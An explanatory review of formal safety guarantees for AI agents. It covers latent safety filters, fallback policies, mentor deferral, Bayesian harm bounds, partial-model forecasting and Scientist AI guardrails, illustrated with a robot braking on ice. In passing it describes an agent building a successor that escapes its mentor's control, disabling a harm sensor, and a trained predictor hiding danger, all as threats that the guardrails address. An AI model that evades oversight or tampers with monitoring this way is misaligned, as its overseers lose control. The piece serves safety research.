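The first filter refused so many safe actions because the planner's encoder had left the block out of its latent description of the scene. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one and safe in the other. The filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. If two states have the same latent description, a filter has to accept an action in both or refuse it in both.

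One way to measure how much an encoder forces a filter to refuse is to group similar latent states and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded dangerous action has to refuse every safe action that shares a cell with a dangerous one. Such actions made up 96–97% of the safe actions for the planner's encoder and 44–46% for the encoder trained on safety labels. Real filters can distinguish between states and actions within a cell, so they refuse less.

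A filter can be too cautious overall and still miss a particular hazard. The filter on the planner's latent state accepted only 1.8% of all dangerous actions, but 15% of those that were dangerous because of the block. These results come from one maze and one world model, so the separate encoder might do less well elsewhere. An encoder trained on known accidents could also discard the features needed to recognize a new kind of hazard, such as the slope of the ramp.

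### Choosing a fallback action

After an alarm, the planner can plan fewer steps ahead. This suits slow tasks where the robot can observe the result of every step. But at 4 m/s, a half-second plan covers only 2 m, and the robot needs 8.15 m to stop on ice. Slowing down before an uncertain area makes short plans more useful, because at 1 m/s the robot stops on level ice in 0.51 m.

A robot can return to covered states when it can undo its last movements. In Mitrano's rope experiment, learned recovery actions brought the rope back to such states, and Cao and Bansal's filter can pull the arm back from a vase before the original controller resumes. The robot can't turn back on the icy ramp, and even where it can, it has to choose a way back from a state where its models may be wrong.

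Stopping, the usual last resort, isn't always safe. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) gives three examples: braking abruptly can spill a hot drink, dropping an object can hurt someone, and freezing can make the robot fall over. In the hotplate experiment, the robot's normal policy was to leave the pan where it was, so doing nothing caused the burning. A filter that froze the robot whenever it was uncertain would have had the same result.

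The robot therefore needs a workable fallback before it has to use one. Mootz and colleagues call a state recoverable if the fallback policy avoids failure from there and ends in a set of states where it can stay safe. Their ideal filter accepts an action only if the next state is also recoverable. If it rejects the action, the robot takes one fallback step instead, which leads to another recoverable state because the remaining fallback steps are still safe. In their maze, the fallback was braking. In all 2,500 cases they checked, it brought the ball to rest, and the ball touched nothing afterwards.

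For the braking robot on ice, the last recoverable point is 8.15 m before the top of the ramp. If engineers calculated it with model A, they would get 1.02 m, and the robot would slide onto the ramp with its brakes on. So the filter also needs information about which model is reliable on the approach.

Asking a person has a similar time limit. If the person takes two seconds to answer, the robot travels 8 m while waiting, so it has to ask while it can still stop, or slow down before asking.

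### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove what asking for help can achieve for an idealised agent with practically unlimited computing power. The agent has a list of world models, each with a posterior probability. At every step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. If four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 7% and 3% and β is 95%, it selects the first three. A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest expected reward under any of the selected models, and the agent finds the policy for which this value is highest.

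The agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a person, who then chooses the action. To decide whether to defer, it samples a world model and a model of the mentor's behaviour from its posterior distributions, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers if this value exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers if the pessimistic value is zero, the lowest possible, because then every policy might lead to disaster. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

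Their safety theorem covers any event E that is simple enough to check and has never happened. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world model μ. The proof uses a variant of μ that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever, and c_E is the variant's prior probability relative to w(μ).

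Suppose the robot has never driven down a slope. The variant in which the first slope ends all reward fits the past data as well as the true model does, so its probability never falls relative to the true model's. If β is high enough for the agent to consider this variant, every plan that takes the slope has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers to the mentor. Nobody has to list slopes as dangerous in advance, and the mentor doesn't have to recognise the danger as long as it avoids it.

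This protection requires extreme pessimism. If the true model has a prior probability of 1% and the variant is a thousandth as probable, 1 − β must be at most one in ten million to keep the risk below 1%. The agent must then consider very improbable models at every step. The theorem also assumes that the true world model is on the list.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect without searching for the worst case. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes worlds that give rewards of −L, for some large L. The agent maximises ordinary expected reward. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar options because it has little to gain from them and a lot to lose.

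The agent defers to a mentor whenever its highest expected value is −1 or less. If p is the probability that every future reward will be −L, the expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1) · p, so the agent defers once p reaches 2/(L + 1). This threshold is 18% for L = 10 and 0.2% for L = 999. The worlds in which every future reward is −L work like a "none of these" component with a large penalty.

The probability p comes from the agent's universal prior, which covers all computable worlds and favours those with short descriptions. If a short program can identify the present moment, for example as the first time the robot reaches a slope, the prior assigns substantial probability to worlds where everything changes at that moment.

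Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. The chance that a takeover starts at a given step falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor shrinks to zero, and they show how fast. The 2020 result covers only one mentor and gives no rate. Their safety bound also no longer depends on how complex the true environment is.

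The agent never causes an event E before a mentor does if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the L that this guarantee requires. The expected number of steps at which the agent defers for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w_μ), where γ is the discount factor and w_μ the prior probability of the true world. For L = 999, γ = 0.9 and w_μ = 1%, that is about 46,000 steps. The limit covers the agent's whole lifetime, but it could still mean a lot of work for a human mentor.

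Neither agent is practical to build. Cohen and Hutter's is intractable except with very simple models, and the Golden Handcuffs agent is incomputable. The Golden Handcuffs agent also doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so the robot's first carpet could make it defer just as its first ramp would. It may also be unable to achieve results that none of its mentors can. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

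A mentor also has to start from whatever situation the agent has created. If a person takes over when the robot is moving at 4 m/s on ice, two metres before the ramp, ordinary braking can't stop it in time.

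## Guarantees when no model describes the whole world

The safety proofs for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent and for the Golden Handcuffs agent both assume that the true world model is among the agent's candidates. For the braking robot, the true model would be a single model that gives the correct probability of everything the sensors will ever report, from the slope of each ramp to the people walking past. Engineers don't have such a model, and the agent may be unable to run one. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, points out that the assumption requires the environment to be simpler than the agent, because a forecaster that combines models needs more computation than any of the models it combines.

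### Why the proofs need a true model

The assumption ensures that the evidence is unlikely ever to count heavily against the truth. Suppose the true model has posterior weight w and gives outcome y the probability p(y), while the combined forecast gives it q(y). After the agent observes y, Bayes' rule changes the weight to w · p(y)/q(y), so 1/w is multiplied by q(y)/p(y). The outcomes really do occur with probabilities p(y), so the average of this factor is

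Σ_y p(y) · q(y)/p(y) = Σ_y q(y) ≤ 1.

So 1/w doesn't rise on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a δ probability of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight never falls below δ times its prior, however long the agent runs. If the prior and δ are both 1%, this floor is 0.01%.

The averaging step works only for a model whose probabilities match the real ones, so a model that is right in one region and wrong elsewhere has no such lower bound. In the record of 100 stops, model B fell about 8,150 nats behind model A, even though B predicted every icy stop correctly.

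### The harm bound

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turn this floor into a limit on risk. Their agent has a list of theories, each of which is a complete probabilistic model of the observations and also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The agent ranks the theories by posterior weight, highest first, and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. With weights of 60%, 30%, 7% and 3% and α = 5%, it keeps the first three.

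Let P* be the prior probability of the true theory. If α < δ · P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every proposed action,

real probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory the agent keeps.

The agent always keeps the true theory, because that theory's weight stays above α and the weights of all theories sum to at most 1.

A guardrail can use this bound to reject any action whose highest predicted harm exceeds a limit. Suppose the robot gives a 99.5% probability to a theory in which the floor is dry and 0.5% to one in which it is icy. If braking late is certain to cause a crash on ice and safe on a dry floor, its average crash risk is 0.5%, which a guardrail that applied a 1% limit to the average would accept. With α at one in 10,000, the robot keeps the icy theory, so the highest predicted crash risk is 100% and the guardrail rejects the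 action.

The bound doesn't require independent observations, so it also covers an agent whose actions affect what it observes next. A simpler version multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its predicted harm, takes the highest product and divides it by δ · P*. The result can exceed 1, which makes it useless as an upper limit on a probability. For example, if δ and P* are both 1%, a theory with a weight of 0.1% that predicts certain harm gives a limit of 10.

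For independent observations from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues prove a version without α or the division. Once there is enough data (the theorem doesn't specify how much), the theory with the highest product predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does. If the true theory is missing from the list, the limit applies only to the risk predicted by the theories closest to the truth on average. For the braking record, the closest theory is model A, which predicts no crash on ice.

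The bound could also help prevent tampering with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts crashes and another predicts what the crash sensor will record. Their forecasts are identical while the sensor works, so data from that period can't favour either. If α is small enough, the agent very probably keeps both theories until the sensor first fails. A guardrail that counts disabling the sensor as harm might then prevent the first attempt to disable it.

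### An experiment with exploding rewards

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a game with ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. An action's average reward is the number of its features that match a hidden pattern of ones, and each reward includes random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and the episode ends, so the agent has to seek high rewards that stay below the threshold. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible patterns as equally likely, so the true theory is always among those it considers.

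When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, where the guardrail rejected few actions. For values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that uses the average prediction of all the theories, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. For a 99% guarantee, α must be below about one in 100,000, which is at the cautious end of this range.

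Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit on the risk of each action was 10%. If every action carried that much risk, 93% of the 25-step episodes would end in an explosion.

Longer lists of theories make the caution worse. Universal priors typically give a theory with a k-bit description a probability of about 2^−k. If a complete theory of the robot's surroundings takes a million bits, α has to be below 2^−1,000,000, so almost any theory that fits the data can block an action. A partial claim, such as "the friction coefficient of this ice is 0.1", is short and can be nearly certain even if every complete description of the surroundings is extremely improbable. Bengio and colleagues list bounds for partial theories among their open problems, along with the excessive caution, the amount of computation posteriors require and errors in learned estimates.

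### A poster on partial theories

Burgess and Cohen work on this open problem in a poster that builds on Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes AI systems with a world model, a specification of unacceptable outcomes and a verifier that checks actions against the specification. Burgess and Cohen want to assemble the world model from theories of different parts of the world. Engineers could then check each theory separately and reuse it in other systems.

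The poster states as proved that if the candidates include an accurate partial model π*, the combined predictions converge to accuracy at the steps where π* is active. Theorem 2 is an inequality that holds with probability 1 − δ at those steps. Burgess and Cohen describe the harm bound as work in progress. They say they are relaxing the assumption that the list contains the true world model and confirming that similar results hold. They next plan to prove that the inequality in Theorem 2 converges towards equality, a result labelled "Theorem 3?" on the poster. No later paper with the proofs seems to have appeared.

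The specialist rule gives one reason to expect such a harm bound. It applies Bayes' rule to the awake specialists and leaves the weights of the sleeping ones unchanged. So if π* gives the true probabilities whenever it is awake, 1/w still doesn't rise on average, and the weight of π* has the same lower bound as before. The agent can therefore rank the awake specialists alone and apply the α test to them. With probability at least 1 − δ, it keeps π* whenever π* is awake. If π* also gives the right probability of harm, the highest probability of harm predicted by the specialists the agent keeps is an upper bound on the real risk.

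For 1,000 specialists with equal starting weights and δ = 1%, α must be below one in 100,000. This limit is far less extreme than 2^−1,000,000, but it still allows a specialist with a tiny weight to block an action.

The argument also works only if π* predicts everything the harm depends on. An accurate ice model gives the stopping distance, but not the chance that someone will step in front of the robot. The probabilities π* assigns must also be exactly right. If a learned model loses 0.001 nats per step compared with the true probabilities, it loses 10 nats over 10,000 steps, enough to push its weight below the floor by a factor of 22,000.

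On the icy ramp, the guarantee depends on how engineers define when model B is active. If B is active on all ice, it makes wrong predictions on the ramp, so it isn't an accurate partial model and the theorem doesn't apply to it. If B is active only on level ice, it can be accurate, but the guarantee doesn't cover the ramp. Someone also has to establish which parts of a model are accurate. *World Models in Pieces* shows that no agent can be uniformly reliable on all goals in a complex environment, and proposes tests that certify the parts an agent models well.

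### Learning a rule that covers only some observations

The convergence result comes from the theory of universal prediction. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if its forecasts eventually become correct on every computable pattern. The best-known example is Solomonoff's mixture, which gives more weight to predictors with shorter programs. If a k-bit program can compute the probabilities that generate the data, the expected sum of the mixture's squared errors is at most about 0.35 · k, plus a constant.

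This guarantee requires a program for the whole sequence, but a useful rule may cover only part of it. In the sequence 00 11 00 00 11, for example, every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. The robot's experience is similar if odd-numbered entries record the surfaces it meets and even-numbered entries record how far it slides. The sliding may follow a simple law even if no short program could predict the surfaces.

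Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, prove that Solomonoff's ordinary mixture can fail to learn the copying rule. Some of its programs print a few bits and then either halt or run forever without printing more. The mixture's probabilities for 0 and 1 therefore sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability it assigns to the sequence ending.

Lattimore and colleagues build a sequence that exploits this gap. They follow the mixture's probabilities as a computer approximates them from below. Whenever the probability of one continuation rises above a tiny limit, they append the other bit. Each addition discards at least that much probability, so the process must stop. Because a short program can carry out this process, the finished string has a fairly high probability, but each possible next bit has almost none. The mixture in effect assigns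 most of the string's probability to the sequence ending there. They then join many such strings and write every bit twice, so the copying rule always holds. Yet at infinitely many even positions, the mixture gives the correct bit a probability that stays clearly below 1.

Dividing the two probabilities by their sum fixes this. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the rescaled mixture learns any computable rule that is right every time it makes a prediction. Their proof relies on a result they knew only from private communication, and it doesn't show how fast the mixture learns.

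Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) give limits on the speed in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. For a k-bit rule, the rescaled mixture's squared errors on the bits the rule predicts add up to at most a constant times k⁴ · 4^k. For 100 bits that is about 10^68 before the constant, and they don't know whether a much smaller limit holds. The sum of the unsquared errors can exceed any fixed limit, though it grows very slowly.

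The limit is much lower for rules that sort inputs into two classes within a fixed computing time, where the total squared error is at most about k³ times a logarithmic factor and a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but any realistic probability distribution over films would be very complex, so a guarantee that depends only on the rule is much more useful.

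*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* recommends another remedy, conditioning every model on the inputs so that no model has to predict them. This works well if the same observations are inputs for every model. But partial models differ in which observations they leave unpredicted, so no single division into inputs and outputs suits them all.

### Partial models as sets of distributions

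Kosoy represents a partial model as a set of probability distributions. The copying rule becomes the set of all distributions over sequences in which even bits copy odd ones. The set is convex, meaning any mixture of two of its members is also a member. The model does not specify which member is the true distribution, and an adversary may choose it.

A partial model can do more than forecast at selected times. It can predict that the next number will be odd without assigning probabilities to individual odd numbers. It can also assign every outcome a probability of at least 10%, which describes a process seen through a noisy sensor. A braking model could predict at least a 99% chance of stopping within 2 m on a dry floor without specifying the exact distance.

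Kosoy proves that for any countable list of partial models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability 1 to any model on the list that the real environment satisfies. An environment can satisfy several partial models at once, and the forecasts then converge to all of them.

The proof uses an imaginary betting market whose prices are the forecasts. Each partial model has gamblers, and if the model is true, they profit whenever the forecasts violate it. A fixed-point theorem shows that prices can be set so that the gamblers as a group make no net profit, which limits how much each gambler can win. Forecasts that kept violating a true model would let its gamblers win without limit, so the violations must fade. The proof doesn't show how quickly this happens, so a planner can't tell how many violations to expect before they fade.

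### A mixture that can use its own forecasts

Kosoy builds a special forecaster for each list of partial models. It would be simpler to turn the copying rule into a complete model that copies on even bits and repeats the mixture's own forecast on odd bits. This doesn't work for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because no model in the class it averages over can compute the mixture's forecasts.

A reflective oracle removes this obstacle. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about randomised programs, such as whether a program will print 1 with a probability above 50%. The programs can query the same oracle, even about themselves. Suppose a program queries the oracle with this question about itself, then prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". A fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead picks "yes" or "no" at random with equal chances, the program prints 1 exactly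 half the time, and at exactly 50% either answer is allowed. With such an oracle, a mixture over all these programs can itself be one of the programs.

Chiang and Wyeth use this to show that the reflective mixture can represent sleeping experts. If different experts predict different stretches of a sequence, the mixture's total log loss is at most the experts' combined loss on their own stretches, plus terms for the lengths of the programs that describe the experts and the switching times. Each expert may use the whole history, including the stretches that others predicted. Chiang and Wyeth don't prove that ordinary Solomonoff induction lacks all these properties, but Lattimore and colleagues' result indicates that it fails when the switching goes on forever.

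Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, extends this to partial models with a comparison argument. Call the reflective mixture ξ. The comparison model ν follows the partial rule where the rule makes a prediction and repeats ξ's forecast everywhere else. With the oracle, ν belongs to the class that ξ averages over. If K is the number of bits needed to describe how to get ν from ξ's forecasts, then ξ gives every sequence at least 2^−(K+C) times the probability that ν gives it, where C is a constant. Taking logarithms gives

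Σ_t ln[ν(x_t)/ξ(x_t)] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2,

where ν(x_t) and ξ(x_t) are the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to the actual bit x_t.

For the copying rule, the forecasts are equal on odd bits, so those terms are ln 1 = 0. On even bits, ν gives the correct bit a probability of 1, so each term is the log loss of the mixture ξ. The total log loss of ξ on the even bits is therefore at most (K + C) · ln 2, wherever the odd bits come from. For a 100-bit rule, this is about 69 nats if C is ignored. The probabilities that ξ gives to wrong even bits also add up to at most about 69, whereas for the rescaled ordinary mixture this sum can grow without limit.

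Kusum's Theorem 2.6 covers rules that give a range instead of a definite prediction. At every history, the rule gives a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the probability that the next bit is 1. A rule that makes no prediction gives the range from 0 to 1. Let d_t be the distance between ξ's forecast and the range at step t, which is zero if the forecast lies inside. If the real probabilities always lie within the ranges, then

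2 · E[Σ_t d_t²] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2,

where K is now the length of the shortest program that computes the limits.

In the proof, ν uses ξ's forecast where it lies in the range and the nearest limit where it doesn't. The real probability lies in the range, so moving the forecast to the nearest limit brings it closer to the truth. The expected saving in log loss compared with ξ is at least the relative entropy between ν's forecast and ξ's, which is at least 2 · d_t² by Pinsker's inequality. For example, if the rule gives a crash a probability of at least 50% and ξ forecasts 20%, then d_t is 0.3 and the expected saving is at least 0.18 nats. The previous inequality bounds the total saving, so such errors must eventually become rare.

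The theorem implies that ξ also learns rules with exact probabilities. This answers a question that Lattimore and colleagues left open, but only for the reflective mixture; the question is still open for ordinary Solomonoff induction.

### What 3,466 errors would mean for a planner

Every forecast that misses the range by more than ε adds more than ε² to the sum. The expected number of such forecasts is therefore at most (K + C) · ln 2 / (2ε²). For a 100-bit rule and ε = 0.1, ignoring C, this is

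100 · 0.693 / (2 · 0.01) ≈ 3,466.

This allowance for errors might be acceptable for a weather service that makes hourly forecasts. But a robot that meets ice ten times in its life would never use up the allowance, so the theorem would provide no useful guarantee for those ten stops. The errors may also come at any time.

One hundred bits is only about 12 characters of text. Each extra bit allows another 35 errors, so an incompressible neural network with a million 16-bit parameters would allow about 550 million errors. The constant C, whose size depends on the coding system, adds to this.

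Small errors can also be dangerous. If the rule gives a crash a probability of 10% and the mixture forecasts 1%, the error is only 0.09 and doesn't count towards the 3,466. Counting every error above 0.01 raises the limit to about 347,000.

Rules that make definite predictions have a tighter limit, but it still allows crashes. Suppose a 100-bit rule correctly identifies every plan that would end in a crash, and the planner accepts a plan if the mixture gives a crash a probability below 1%. Each crash adds at least 4.6 nats to the mixture's log loss, which can total at most 69 nats, so up to 15 crashes are possible. If the planner accepts only risks below one in a million, up to five are still possible. The planner could rule out even the first crash only by rejecting every plan with a forecast risk above 2^−100. The harm bound requires similarly extreme caution when the true theory has a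 tiny prior.

The comparison argument works however the unpredicted observations arise, so a planner's choices can't invalidate it. But the planner's search favours plans whose risk the mixture underestimates, so more of the allowed errors may be crashes. Like the specialist bound, the theorem doesn't cover forecasts about rejected plans.

### Weighted hypotheses as a guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a practical system based on similar Bayesian principles. Its world model generates explanations of the data and weights them by posterior probability. A neural network, called the inference machine, uses the weighted explanations to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. The system has no goals of its own, but it can check an agent's proposed actions and block those whose estimated probability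 of harm is too high. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to fine-tune an existing language model to generate the explanations. They want to train a later version from scratch to approximate the posterior.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the guardrail more precise by comparing the log-odds of harm if the system acts with the log-odds if it abstains. If acting raises the log-odds by more than a threshold, the system gives no prediction, which can trigger a safe fallback. For example, if acting has a 5% risk of a crash and abstaining has a 1% risk, the difference is 1.65 nats, so a threshold of 1 would block the action. If the risks are 91% and 90%, the difference is only 0.12 nats and the guardrail allows the action. This makes sense for a robot already sliding down the ramp, because doing nothing is about as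 dangerous.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that hides danger. They group possible predictors by training loss. The probability is at most R · C, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers are small but don't measure them for a real system. They expect R to be small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

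A crash on the icy ramp is a different kind of failure because it takes only one wrong prediction, which an honest predictor can make if the data contain no slopes. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, because it measures safety against the posterior, not the real world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues treat as a separate question whether the data are sufficient to recognise a hazard.

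Predictions can also change the outcomes they describe. If the system announces that the robot will stop in time, someone may step into its path. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore have the predictor treat its published answer as an action and estimate the consequences. Sometimes several answers would each come true if published. Separate code that people can inspect then chooses among them, using stated criteria such as safety. The consequences don't feed back into the current training run, so the predictor gets no reward for steering people.

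None of these methods can compute its ideal forecasts exactly for a realistic world. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but nobody can tell when they have settled. The harm bound needs posterior weights for every theory, and Scientist AI approximates them with a neural network. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that a network's quick answers can be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. They propose having the system generate explanations, evaluate each one and average the results, which takes more computing time. But the network still evaluates each explanation, so it could repeat the same error about the ramp.
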